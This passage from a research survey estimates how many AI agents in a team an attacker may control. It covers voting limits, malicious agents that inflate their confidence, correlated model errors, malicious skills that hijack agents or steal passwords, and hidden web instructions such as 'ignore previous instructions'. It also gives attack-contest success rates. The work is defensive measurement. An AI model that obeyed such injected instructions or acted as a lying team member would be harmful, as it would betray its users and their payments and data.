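| Lee and colleagues | 3 of 7, or 3 of 9 | 43%, 33% | none given, but 3 is the most their condition allows for seven agents |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 of 7, or 14 of 15 | 86%, 93% | an extreme test, far beyond one third |

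None of these numbers comes from a count of compromised agents.

Jo's test shows that even the theoretical limit can be too optimistic. With eight honest evaluators, an honest answer won against up to six hostile evaluators but lost against seven, although the honest ones were still in the majority. Jo combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An honest majority stops hostile scores from moving this point arbitrarily far, but this guarantee means little when scores can only range from 0 to 100. The honest evaluators also disagreed, giving one wrong answer scores from 49 to 100, and it outranked two correct answers. The test covered a single question, so it is only an illustration.

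### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues gave teams of seven agents ten school maths problems. When six of the seven were malicious and every agent could read all the others' answers, the team still got nine of the ten right. Teams of simulated "traditional" agents, which gave fixed answers, tolerated at most two or three malicious members. Zheng and colleagues conclude that teams of language-model agents can often tolerate a larger malicious fraction than the classical limit of one third.

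However, the prompt for the six malicious agents told them to be helpful assistants and solve the problem step by step, with no instructions to do harm. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. Before any discussion, 63 to 71 per cent of the seven agents' answers were already right, depending on the network. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six were right at least 57 per cent of the time. On average, only 2 to 2.6 of the seven agents started with a wrong answer. That is 29 to 37 per cent of the team, or close to one third.

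The team did worse when the weaker model was wrong more often. A second set had ten questions that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Only 23 to 34 per cent of the first answers were acceptable. In a star-shaped network, where the other agents talk only to the one in the middle, the team got nine questions right when the honest agent was in the middle and one right when a malicious agent was.

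Zheng and colleagues then tested their own method, which gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the team picks the answer with the highest average confidence. Confidence is either a number the agent states or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

The classifier version produced the more impressive result, with the team choosing the right answer to all ten maths problems even though the six malicious agents really were wrong every time. It did the same with 14 malicious agents out of 15. But the classifier could read the malicious agents' internals without interference, which a real attacker would be unlikely to allow. In wider tests it judged only about 85 per cent of maths answers correctly, and Zheng and colleagues had picked the ten problems to separate the two models. Ten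 problems is also a small sample, since a method that is right 74 per cent of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts.

### Why the one-third limit still stands

The one-third limit applies to machines that cannot tell from a message's contents whether it is good or bad. For example, if two customers request the last item in a shop at the same moment, the shop's servers may process either request first, as long as they all use the same sequence. Neither sequence is more correct, so more computation would not help a server choose between them.

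A maths answer is different because an agent can check it by working through the problem again. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that in a debate, an agent with a correct step can offer an argument that the others can verify. If every agent could check answers perfectly, a wrong answer would do no more harm than a missing one. The team would then need only f̂ + 1 members, as for crashes, so seven agents could tolerate six bad ones.

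The malicious agents in the experiment were also far weaker than those the limit allows for. None lied about its confidence, told different neighbours different things or worked with the others. Success against them on ten questions does not contradict a limit on worst-case guarantees.

Many real decisions fall between these cases. Agents that vote on a payment can check the invoice against the order, but they may be unable to check whether a manager really approved the payment.

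### Agents that lie about their confidence

Lee and colleagues tested what happens to confidence weighting when a hostile agent always reports a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with a method in which each agent judges its neighbours' answers itself. The agent works out the problem, scores each answer it receives from 0 to 1, and discards up to F of the answers that score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

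Most of the teams had four agents with a strong model, two with a weak model and one hostile agent. In the last test below, there were three hostile agents and no weak ones. The ranges cover different networks:

| Test | Strong agents' first answers | Team, reported confidence | Team, own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 77–81% | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 83–85% | 17–27% | 73–83% |
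| AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 (maths contest) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

In these experiments, who assigned the confidence mattered much more than how many agents were hostile. By lying, a single hostile agent ruined the method that relied on reported confidence. When agents judged for themselves, the number of hostile agents made no clear difference. In a smaller test with 30 maths problems, the team got 80 to 90 per cent right with one hostile agent and 83 to 93 per cent with two or three.

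But this protection takes 91 model calls per question with seven agents and six rounds, and in most of these tests the team was about as accurate as one strong agent working alone. In the last test, the four honest agents had all solved every problem before the discussion began. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100 per cent, so the discussion lowered the score by 7 points.

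The hostile agents were also easy to detect, because they answered with solutions to unrelated questions. Plausible wrong answers would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers.

### One faulty agent in different structures

Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent in each team and varied the team's structure. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents communicate with one another. In a hierarchical team, one agent directs or judges the others. They tested six existing systems, two of each kind, on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, translating texts and judging texts. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

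One faulty agent lowered the average score by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. (The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 points under two ways of adding errors, without explanation.) The adversary fraction does not account for this ranking. The faulty agent was one of three or five in the linear teams and one of three or four in the hierarchical teams, so the fractions averaged 27 and 29 per cent, yet the score fell about four times as much in the linear teams.

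Errors by an agent that gives instructions did more harm than errors by one that carries them out. The loss also depended on the task, averaging 22.6 points for code but only 4.7 for translation, where a small error affects the result less.

In one linear team of three, accuracy on coding problems fell from 76.2 to 43.3 per cent when the coder was faulty. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Accuracy rose to 75.0 per cent, recovering 96.4 per cent of the loss. The agents ran GPT-3.5, so current models may have a different baseline accuracy.

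Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of the structures in a much larger study, *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran more than 29,000 trials in which messages between agents were lost, late or damaged. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage arose at the step where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In a flat team, the second agent could often get the same evidence another way.

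The two results are compatible if teams do well when they have a second route to the information. Huang and colleagues think their hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the deciding agent apparently depended on a single message. A designer should therefore look for agents whose failure no other agent can make up for, whatever the structure is called. Changing the structure also helped more than changing the model, since switching to a flat team rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs and switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

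### None of the agents or nearly all of them

All these experiments fix the number of bad agents in advance. That makes sense if agents fail independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies, which suggests that better models will still share mistakes.

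Voting among such models adds little accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about

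n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average ρ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes the nine worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The items were ones on which people often disagree too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible, but a test on choosing the better of two replies also gave about two votes. However many agents join, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. Here that is 2.6.

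Copies of one model are worth even less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model, so any number of copies is worth between 1 and 1.9 independent votes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject facts, code and solutions. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, which is measured on a different scale from ρ. This correlation was typically 1.00 for repeated answers from one model and about 0.6 for models from different families. By their formula, if each agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and this correlation is 0.6, the majority vote of even an unlimited number of agents will be wrong 14 per cent of the time.

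These figures describe mistakes rather than compromised agents, but an instruction that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the other copies that read it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple model of shared failure that also works for this case. With probability ρ, all agents fail or succeed together, and otherwise each fails or succeeds independently.

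Take the ten programs that vote on a payment, and suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. On average one of them is, whatever the correlation. The table gives the chance that more are compromised than the designer allowed for:

| f̂ | Independent agents | Shared fate, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.1% |

If the agents are compromised independently, each increase in f̂ makes the team much safer. If they can all be compromised together, raising f̂ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk only slightly, and the risk never falls below 6 per cent because all ten agents are compromised in that share of cases. Six hostile votes are enough to release the payment, which happens in about one in 6,800 cases if the agents are independent and one in 17 if they are not.

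The 10 per cent and the 0.6 are only examples, and the pattern does not depend on them. For a team of copies, money would be better spent on lowering ρ than on a higher f̂. Using models from different families helps somewhat, but giving the agents different documents to read may help more, because one poisoned document then cannot reach them all.

### A share that grows during a run

An attacker may not need to reach every agent, because agents read one another's messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can take over a whole network of agents that trust it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Agent Smith*, which showed that malicious behaviour can pass between agents through their conversations and stored memories.

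Wrong answers can also spread very fast. In Lee and colleagues' common-sense test, one liar among seven reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 85 to 17 per cent when everyone could read everyone's answers and the team relied on reported confidence. On a network with fewer links, accuracy fell from 83 to 39 per cent. The attacker did not control the honest agents, but when they adopted the wrong answer, they affected that question as hostile agents would have. Accidental damage also spreads. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, 89.4 per cent of the message faults had recorded effects later in the run, and about a fifth of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate warning.

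A simple calculation shows what spread does to the adversary fraction. Let x be the share of hostile agents and β the number of others that each one converts per round while almost everyone is still honest. If operators restore a share r of the hostile agents in every round, the next round's share is

x + βx(1 − x) − rx.

Suppose that each hostile agent writes to five others per round and one message in ten succeeds, so β is 0.5. A filter that stops half of the successful messages lowers β to 0.25. Starting from 1 per cent hostile, the share develops as follows:

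| Defence | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 41% | 100% |
| Filter | 3% | 9% | 100% |
| Restore 30% of hostile agents per round | 2% | 6% | 40% |
| Both | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

If one agent in a hundred is hostile at the start, a large team that has no defence and can tolerate a third of its agents being hostile fails in the tenth round. The filter alone delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. The hostile share shrinks only if r is larger than β, so the designer has to restore hostile agents faster than they convert others. In a team of ten, chance can make the outcome much better or worse than these averages.

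The f̂ such a team needs depends on how long it runs. An f̂ of 10 per cent could be enough for a task that ends after five rounds. A team that runs for weeks needs either a β below r or an f̂ larger than any method can provide.

Restoring an agent also requires restoring its memory. Chu warns that a document an agent retrieves during a web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Restarting the program with the corrupted memory intact would leave r at zero.

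The evidence on defences mostly concerns ordinary errors. Huang and colleagues' inspector, a filter of the kind in the table, worked well against a faulty coder, but a message that misleads the team may also mislead an inspector built on the same model. Zhou and colleagues found that recovering damaged evidence worked only while an unaffected route to it remained. Designers have little evidence on how to defend against attacks that persist or spread slowly. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, although attacks had already been documented for three of them. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that carry over from one session to the next.

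## Malicious add-ons and injected instructions: the first measured rates for AI agents

None of the experiments on agent teams based its fraction of hostile agents on observed counts. Since early 2026, researchers have published counts of malicious add-ons that users install and of malicious instructions in text that agents read, both of which can make an AI agent act against its user.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with program code, that teaches an agent a task such as reviewing software or making slides. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced the format in October 2025, and agents from several other companies can also use it. Public catalogues offer skills for download, often with little or no security review. Once installed, a skill typically has the same access to files and passwords as the user. For example, a skill called math-calculator did sums but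 also contained code that gave a stranger control of the user's computer.

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the agent treats as a command. The text may be in a web page, an email or a file that the agent opens while doing something else, so the user doesn't have to install anything.

### From 26 per cent to 0.16 per cent

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from the same marketplaces a month later and confirmed 157 as malicious. That is 0.16 per cent, about 1/160 of the vulnerability rate in the first study.

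Most of the gap comes from the definition. Liu, Wang and colleagues count deliberate harm, careless programming and features that someone could misuse, because their scanner cannot distinguish between them. A skill counts even if its only fault is not specifying which version of another program it needs. Skills for testing computer security had the highest rate, 67.4 per cent, because they deliberately do much of what the scanner looks for. Only 5.2 per cent of all skills had features that the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent, which is still 33 times the confirmed share.

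To observe harmful behavior directly, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran 4,287 skills flagged by an automatic search. Each ran for up to a minute in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed those by hand. The marketplaces later removed or delisted all 157 skills confirmed as malicious.

The 0.16 per cent is a lower bound, and the true rate may be much higher. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9 per cent of this sample were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. Scaled up, that adds about 78 malicious skills and raises the rate to 0.24 per cent. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained code that runs only under some condition the one-minute test had not met. The paper does not establish how much of this code is harmful. If all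 of it were, the malicious share would be about 4 per cent.

A single scan by the security company Snyk found a similar spread. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a catalogue for the agent program OpenClaw. They found a critical problem, such as a hidden instruction or a suspicious download, in 534 skills (13.4 per cent). They confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9 per cent) but did not have time to review every flagged skill.

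Snyk's technical report counts 1,467 skills with security issues, a category that includes careless handling of passwords and is much broader than malicious payloads. The headline of the company's own announcement (Snyk, 2026) describes all 1,467 as malicious payloads, and *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this description. A designer who did the same would assume that 37 per cent of ClawHub was malicious, about 19 times the confirmed share.

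### Why the catalogue matters

A second audit of ClawHub, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, again 1.9 per cent. This is about 12 times the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues measured elsewhere. Different methods may explain part of the gap, but attackers had also specifically targeted ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the technology company Cisco as saying that one campaign, ClawHavoc, planted more than 800 skills there, roughly 20 per cent of the catalogue.

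That percentage implies a catalogue of about 4,000 skills, close to its size when Snyk scanned it in early February. Snyk found only 534 skills with a critical problem, so many of the 800 must have been added later or missed by its scanner. Wang and colleagues report that ClawHub had more than 30,000 skills by March. The same 800 would then have made up less than 3 per cent, even if nobody had removed any.

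One attacker can easily publish many skills, much as one can create many Sybil identities, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, of which one publisher produced 85, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher, their rate of malicious skills would have been 0.07 per cent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 relied on the same trick, which it attributes to a few large campaigns.

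Broader collections have lower rates. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven catalogues, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 by hand (0.27 per cent of those scanned). Of nearly 900,000 skills scanned between March and May 2026, the security company ESET (2026) classed more than 3,000 as malicious (0.33 per cent) and about 25,000 as suspicious (2.8 per cent).

According to the full report, ESET had scanned 60,000 skills by the start of that period and blocked about 600, or 1 per cent. The number of malicious skills therefore rose fivefold, while their share of all skills scanned fell by two thirds. ESET also defines "malicious" more broadly than Liu, Chen and colleagues. It counts tools for simulated break-ins, which defenders also use, and a skill whose author could have changed it to steal users' access keys but apparently had not.

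| Who counted | Where and when | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | two marketplaces, December 2025 | any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | a critical problem | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | two marketplaces, December 2025 | features suggesting malice | 5.2% |
| ESET | popular catalogues, March to May 2026 | suspicious | 2.8% |
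| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| ESET | popular catalogues, March to May 2026 | malicious, including attack tools | 0.33% |
| Wang and colleagues | seven catalogues, early 2026 | malicious, confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | two marketplaces, January 2026 | malicious, confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |

Three groups using different methods put the share of malicious skills in broad catalogues at 0.16 to 0.33 per cent. Their results agree more closely than the headlines suggest, although all three may have missed the same dormant code.

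### From the catalogue to the agent

The share of malicious skills in the catalogue can't be used directly as an adversary fraction, because users install some skills more often than others, an agent may never run a skill it has installed, and a malicious skill that runs may fail to take over the agent.

Snyk's announcement gives a 13 per cent chance that a skill installed in the past month contains a critical flaw, but this holds only if people pick skills at random. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh, they found no critical problems. Popularity is still not a reliable guide. They warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and several malicious skills had many downloads before their removal. *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* (Underhill, 2026) describes an audit of more than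 2,890 widely used skills, which found vulnerabilities in 41.7 per cent of them. Because that figure counts vulnerabilities, it does not contradict the clean result for malicious skills.

The share of agents under an attacker's control can be much smaller than the share of malicious skills in a catalogue, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 skills, 16 of them malicious, and the 100 most popular skills are all harmless and account for 90 per cent of installations. If the other 9,900 share the rest equally, malicious skills make up 0.016 per cent of installations, a tenth of their share of the catalogue. An agent with five skills then has a 0.08 per cent chance of having a malicious one. If a fifth of the agents that have one ever run it, and the attack works half the time, about one agent in 12,000 comes under an attacker's control. Attackers who push their skills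 up the popularity ranking could make the installed share higher than the catalogue share.

The last two steps depend on how agents work and what attackers want. An agent normally reads only a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task needs it, so some installed skills never run. Liu, Chen and colleagues class 110 of their 157 skills as data thieves and 16 as agent hijackers, which override the agent's instructions. Eight more do both. When ten programs vote on a payment, a stolen password is a serious loss but doesn't necessarily make any of them cast a hostile vote. The 24 skills that override instructions are only 0.024 per cent of the catalogue, but that would be too low as an upper limit because the data thieves also download and run outside code, which could later change how the agent votes.

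A count of malicious skills leaves out harmless ones, but a single harmless skill can matter more than all the malicious ones. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a skill that regularly checks the company's website for new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever runs the site could use this skill to take over Moltbook's entire user base of 1.5 million.

### Ten agents with five skills each

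Suppose each of ten agents has five skills, picked at random from a catalogue in which 0.16 per cent are malicious, and an agent counts as affected if any of its skills is malicious. If the agents' owners choose independently, they make 50 picks in total, and the probability that at least one agent is affected is 1 − 0.9984⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent. If all ten agents share the same five skills, the probability is 1 − 0.9984⁵, or 0.8 per cent, but a malicious skill then affects all ten.

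The expected number of affected agents is 0.08 in both cases. The chance of having more than the designer allowed for is very different:

| f̂ | Skills chosen independently | Same five skills for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

If one affected agent is enough to cause the loss, such as by leaking a customer list, sharing skills is almost ten times safer than choosing them independently, and it leaves five skills to inspect instead of up to 50. If the team votes and can tolerate three hostile members, choosing skills independently is nearly 10,000 times safer. Raising f̂ does not make a team that shares skills any safer.

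Sharing even one skill removes most of the benefit of choosing skills independently. If the ten agents have one skill in common and choose the other four separately, there is a 0.16 per cent chance that the common skill affects all ten. That is about 2,000 times the chance that more than three are affected when the agents choose every skill separately. Many teams will share at least one skill, if only because the same company set up all the agents.

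Choosing skills separately doesn't guarantee separate attackers either. One publisher published 54 per cent of the malicious skills, so two different malicious skills picked at random have about a 29 per cent chance of both coming from that publisher.

The choice of rate changes the result just as much. At ClawHub's 1.9 per cent, the chance of at least one affected agent is 62 per cent with independent choices and 9 per cent with shared ones. Snyk's 13.4 per cent does not measure malice. Using it would raise those figures to 99.9 and 51 per cent, and a designer might wrongly conclude that no team could use skills.

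### Hostile instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages (one in 124,000) and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (one in 87,000).

Few of these instructions look like attempts to take over an agent. The researchers added about 3,300 examples from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 by purpose. More than half were instructions to produce nonsense, apparently meant to spoil the work of programs that copy websites. Thousands were meant to protect content or expose automated visitors. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to steal data. Even if all ten pages came from the main sample, the rate would be one page in 120 million.

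These rates are also lower bounds. The search relied on known phrases, so it could miss commands that were disguised or written in other languages. It left out most pages behind a login and could miss instructions that a hostile site showed only to AI agents. A similar search by Google found mainly pranks and experiments, but the number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year.

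In one test, models rarely obeyed the hostile instructions they read. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. Small models obeyed in 4.2 per cent of trials, large open models in 1.2 per cent, and medium-sized and closed commercial models in 0.6 per cent. The models had no tools, so the test measures only whether a page can distract them from a summary, not whether it can make them take actions such as sending money.

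An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across about three such instructions a year. If it obeyed 0.6 per cent of them, it would obey one about every 54 years, and that instruction would probably be nonsense. Real agents do not read pages at random, however, and the researchers found these instructions less often on the most popular sites and more often on some kinds of site, such as job listings, where applicants may try to influence an automated recruiter.

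### Success per attempt

Rates rise when skilled people target a particular agent. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times (3.4 per cent). A later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), covered only instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2 per cent). The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

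These averages include failed ideas and beginners' attempts. When attacks were selected from the 2025 contest, a single try achieved 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden actions, depending on the model, and ten tries achieved nearly all of them on most models. In the contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7 per cent of single "very strong" attacks succeeded against the same model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

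The laboratories' own documents show that success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 per cent for hidden instructions, compared with about 0.05 per cent for commands that a user typed directly to the strongest model.

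Newer models may do better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on an external benchmark by Gray Swan. The contests continue, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, so a designer can look for a rate for the model in use.

None of these percentages is an adversary fraction. An agent that nobody attacks stays honest however weak its defences are, and one that accepts email from strangers may face the same attacker a hundred times. The benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5 show what repetition does:

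| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The last column assumes that each attempt has the same 4.7 per cent chance of success. The measured rate rises more slowly than that column, which suggests that some cases are much harder to break than others. Repeated attempts on the same case may therefore often have the same result.

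Suppose ten copies of one model vote on a payment after reading the same hostile invoice, which has a 3.2 per cent chance of fooling each of them. Six or more would be fooled about once in five million such invoices if the copies responded independently, but about once in 31 if they all responded alike. The real rate is probably much closer to once in 31, because the copies share a model and read the same document. An attacker can also send another invoice the next day.

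## The data a designer needs and how to turn them into a number

A company that wants AI agents to approve its payments can look up how many skills in a catalogue are malicious and how often hidden instructions succeed. Neither figure is the share of its own agents that an attacker will control. To estimate that share, the company needs seven measurements:

| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
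| A defined population | 40 compromised agents are 4% of 1,000 but 0.004% of a million |
| New compromises per agent per month | The compromised share depends on how fast agents fall |
| Time until removal | The longer intruders stay, the more of them are present at once |
| Share by weight | One fast relay or rich account can matter more than a hundred small ones |
| How many fall together | A higher f̂ helps little if all agents fall at once |
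| Detection error | A raw count includes false alarms and leaves out misses |
| Attacker's cost per agent | It limits how many agents an opponent can afford |

The rate can differ between agents. Frank and colleagues suggest that when several organisations run a system together, its designer could assign a lower probability of failure to a partner with a long-standing contract than to a member from an enemy state.

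### What the public sources leave out

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. It covers how intruders got in, who noticed them and how long they stayed. But it includes only break-ins that Mandiant investigated, and nobody knows how many machines could have had one, so there is no denominator for calculating a compromise rate.

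The choice of cases also affects the results. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes unnoticed, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of 3 days for 661 cases that the security company selected from its own work, 84 per cent of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Among Sophos's cases, the median was 5 days when a client called for help and 2 days when Sophos was already monitoring the client's network.

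Botnet counts give the number of infected devices, but the total number of similar devices is usually a guess. A count of every device a botnet ever infected would also overstate its size on any one day.

Drug regulators have a similar problem when doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. The same caution applies to databases of AI incidents.

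Public reports rarely show how many agents are compromised together, but they contain some clues. Sophos traced 67 per cent of its cases to compromised identities, such as stolen passwords. Attackers typically targeted Active Directory, which manages accounts across a Windows network, within 3.4 hours of getting in. Anyone who controls Active Directory can often log in to many machines, so a designer should not assume that machines on one such network are compromised independently.

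Safety engineers describe shared failure with the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events that disable the whole group. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised and the beta factor is 10 per cent, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one event compromises every agent.

Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee a low beta factor. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that designers of AI voting systems should measure how much voting weight ends up behind the same wrong answer, instead of counting providers or prompts. In the simulations in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), three AI reviewers checked unsafe tasks, and the check failed if at least two were wrong. It failed on at most 1.3 per cent of the tasks without a shared fault, and on 99.6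 per cent when all three reviewers relied on the same faulty observation. The higher rate applies only when the shared fault has already occurred, so a designer still has to find out how often that happens.

### From a yearly rate to a share at one moment

Epidemiologists often need to know how many people are ill at one time when they have data only on new cases. They use the relation

share ill at one time ≈ rate of new cases × average duration.

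HealthKnowledge, a public-health teaching site, gives the example of diarrhoea, which lasts only a few days, so the share of people who have it is low relative to the number of new cases. YHEC's *Prevalence* (2016) says this relation between new cases, duration and share holds only when the share is fairly low and the numbers are stable, so it does not hold in the middle of an epidemic.

The same calculation works for compromised agents. If attackers compromise 1 per cent of agents a year and each intrusion lasts 11 days, the share compromised at one time is 1% × 11/365, or 0.03 per cent. More recent and longer dwell times give higher shares:

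| Duration of each intrusion | Share compromised at one time |
|---|---|
| 3 days (Sophos, median) | 0.008% |
| 11 days (Mandiant, median for 2024) | 0.03% |
| 14 days (Mandiant, median for 2025) | 0.04% |
| 122 days (Mandiant, median for espionage) | 0.33% |
| 393 days (Mandiant, average for the BRICKSTORM backdoor) | 1.1% |

The type of attacker therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than 100, even at the same yearly rate.

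The formula requires the average duration, but the surveys mostly report medians, which a few very long intrusions barely affect. Suppose nine intrusions in ten last 14 days and the tenth lasts 393. The median is 14 days but the average is 52, so the compromised share is 0.14 per cent, not the 0.04 per cent calculated from the median.

Dwell times are also too short for this purpose because they end when somebody notices the intruder, who may not be removed until later. The surveys leave out intruders nobody has noticed. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. A company with such logs cannot tell when a 393-day intrusion began.

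### Correcting a scanner's count

A designer may have a count of suspicious agents at one moment instead of a yearly rate. That count needs two corrections, because a scanner misses some compromised agents and flags some honest ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a formula that medical researchers have used since 1978. In terms of agents, it is

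actual share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Sensitivity is the fraction of compromised agents that the scanner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of honest agents that it flags. If a scanner with a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent flags 2.8 per cent of agents, the share of agents that are compromised is (0.028 − 0.02)/(0.87 − 0.02), or about 0.9 per cent. Out of 10,000 agents, the scanner would flag 280, of which about 82 would be compromised and 198 honest. It would miss about 12 compromised agents.

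When few agents are compromised, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 87% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 87% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 87% | 3% | below zero |

A result below zero means the assumed error rates do not fit the scan. If 3 per cent of honest agents set off the scanner, it should have flagged about 3 per cent of all agents even with no attacker present.

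A designer therefore has to test the scanner on many agents known to be honest. Edwards and colleagues show why with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that checked the test included only 32 women without HIV.

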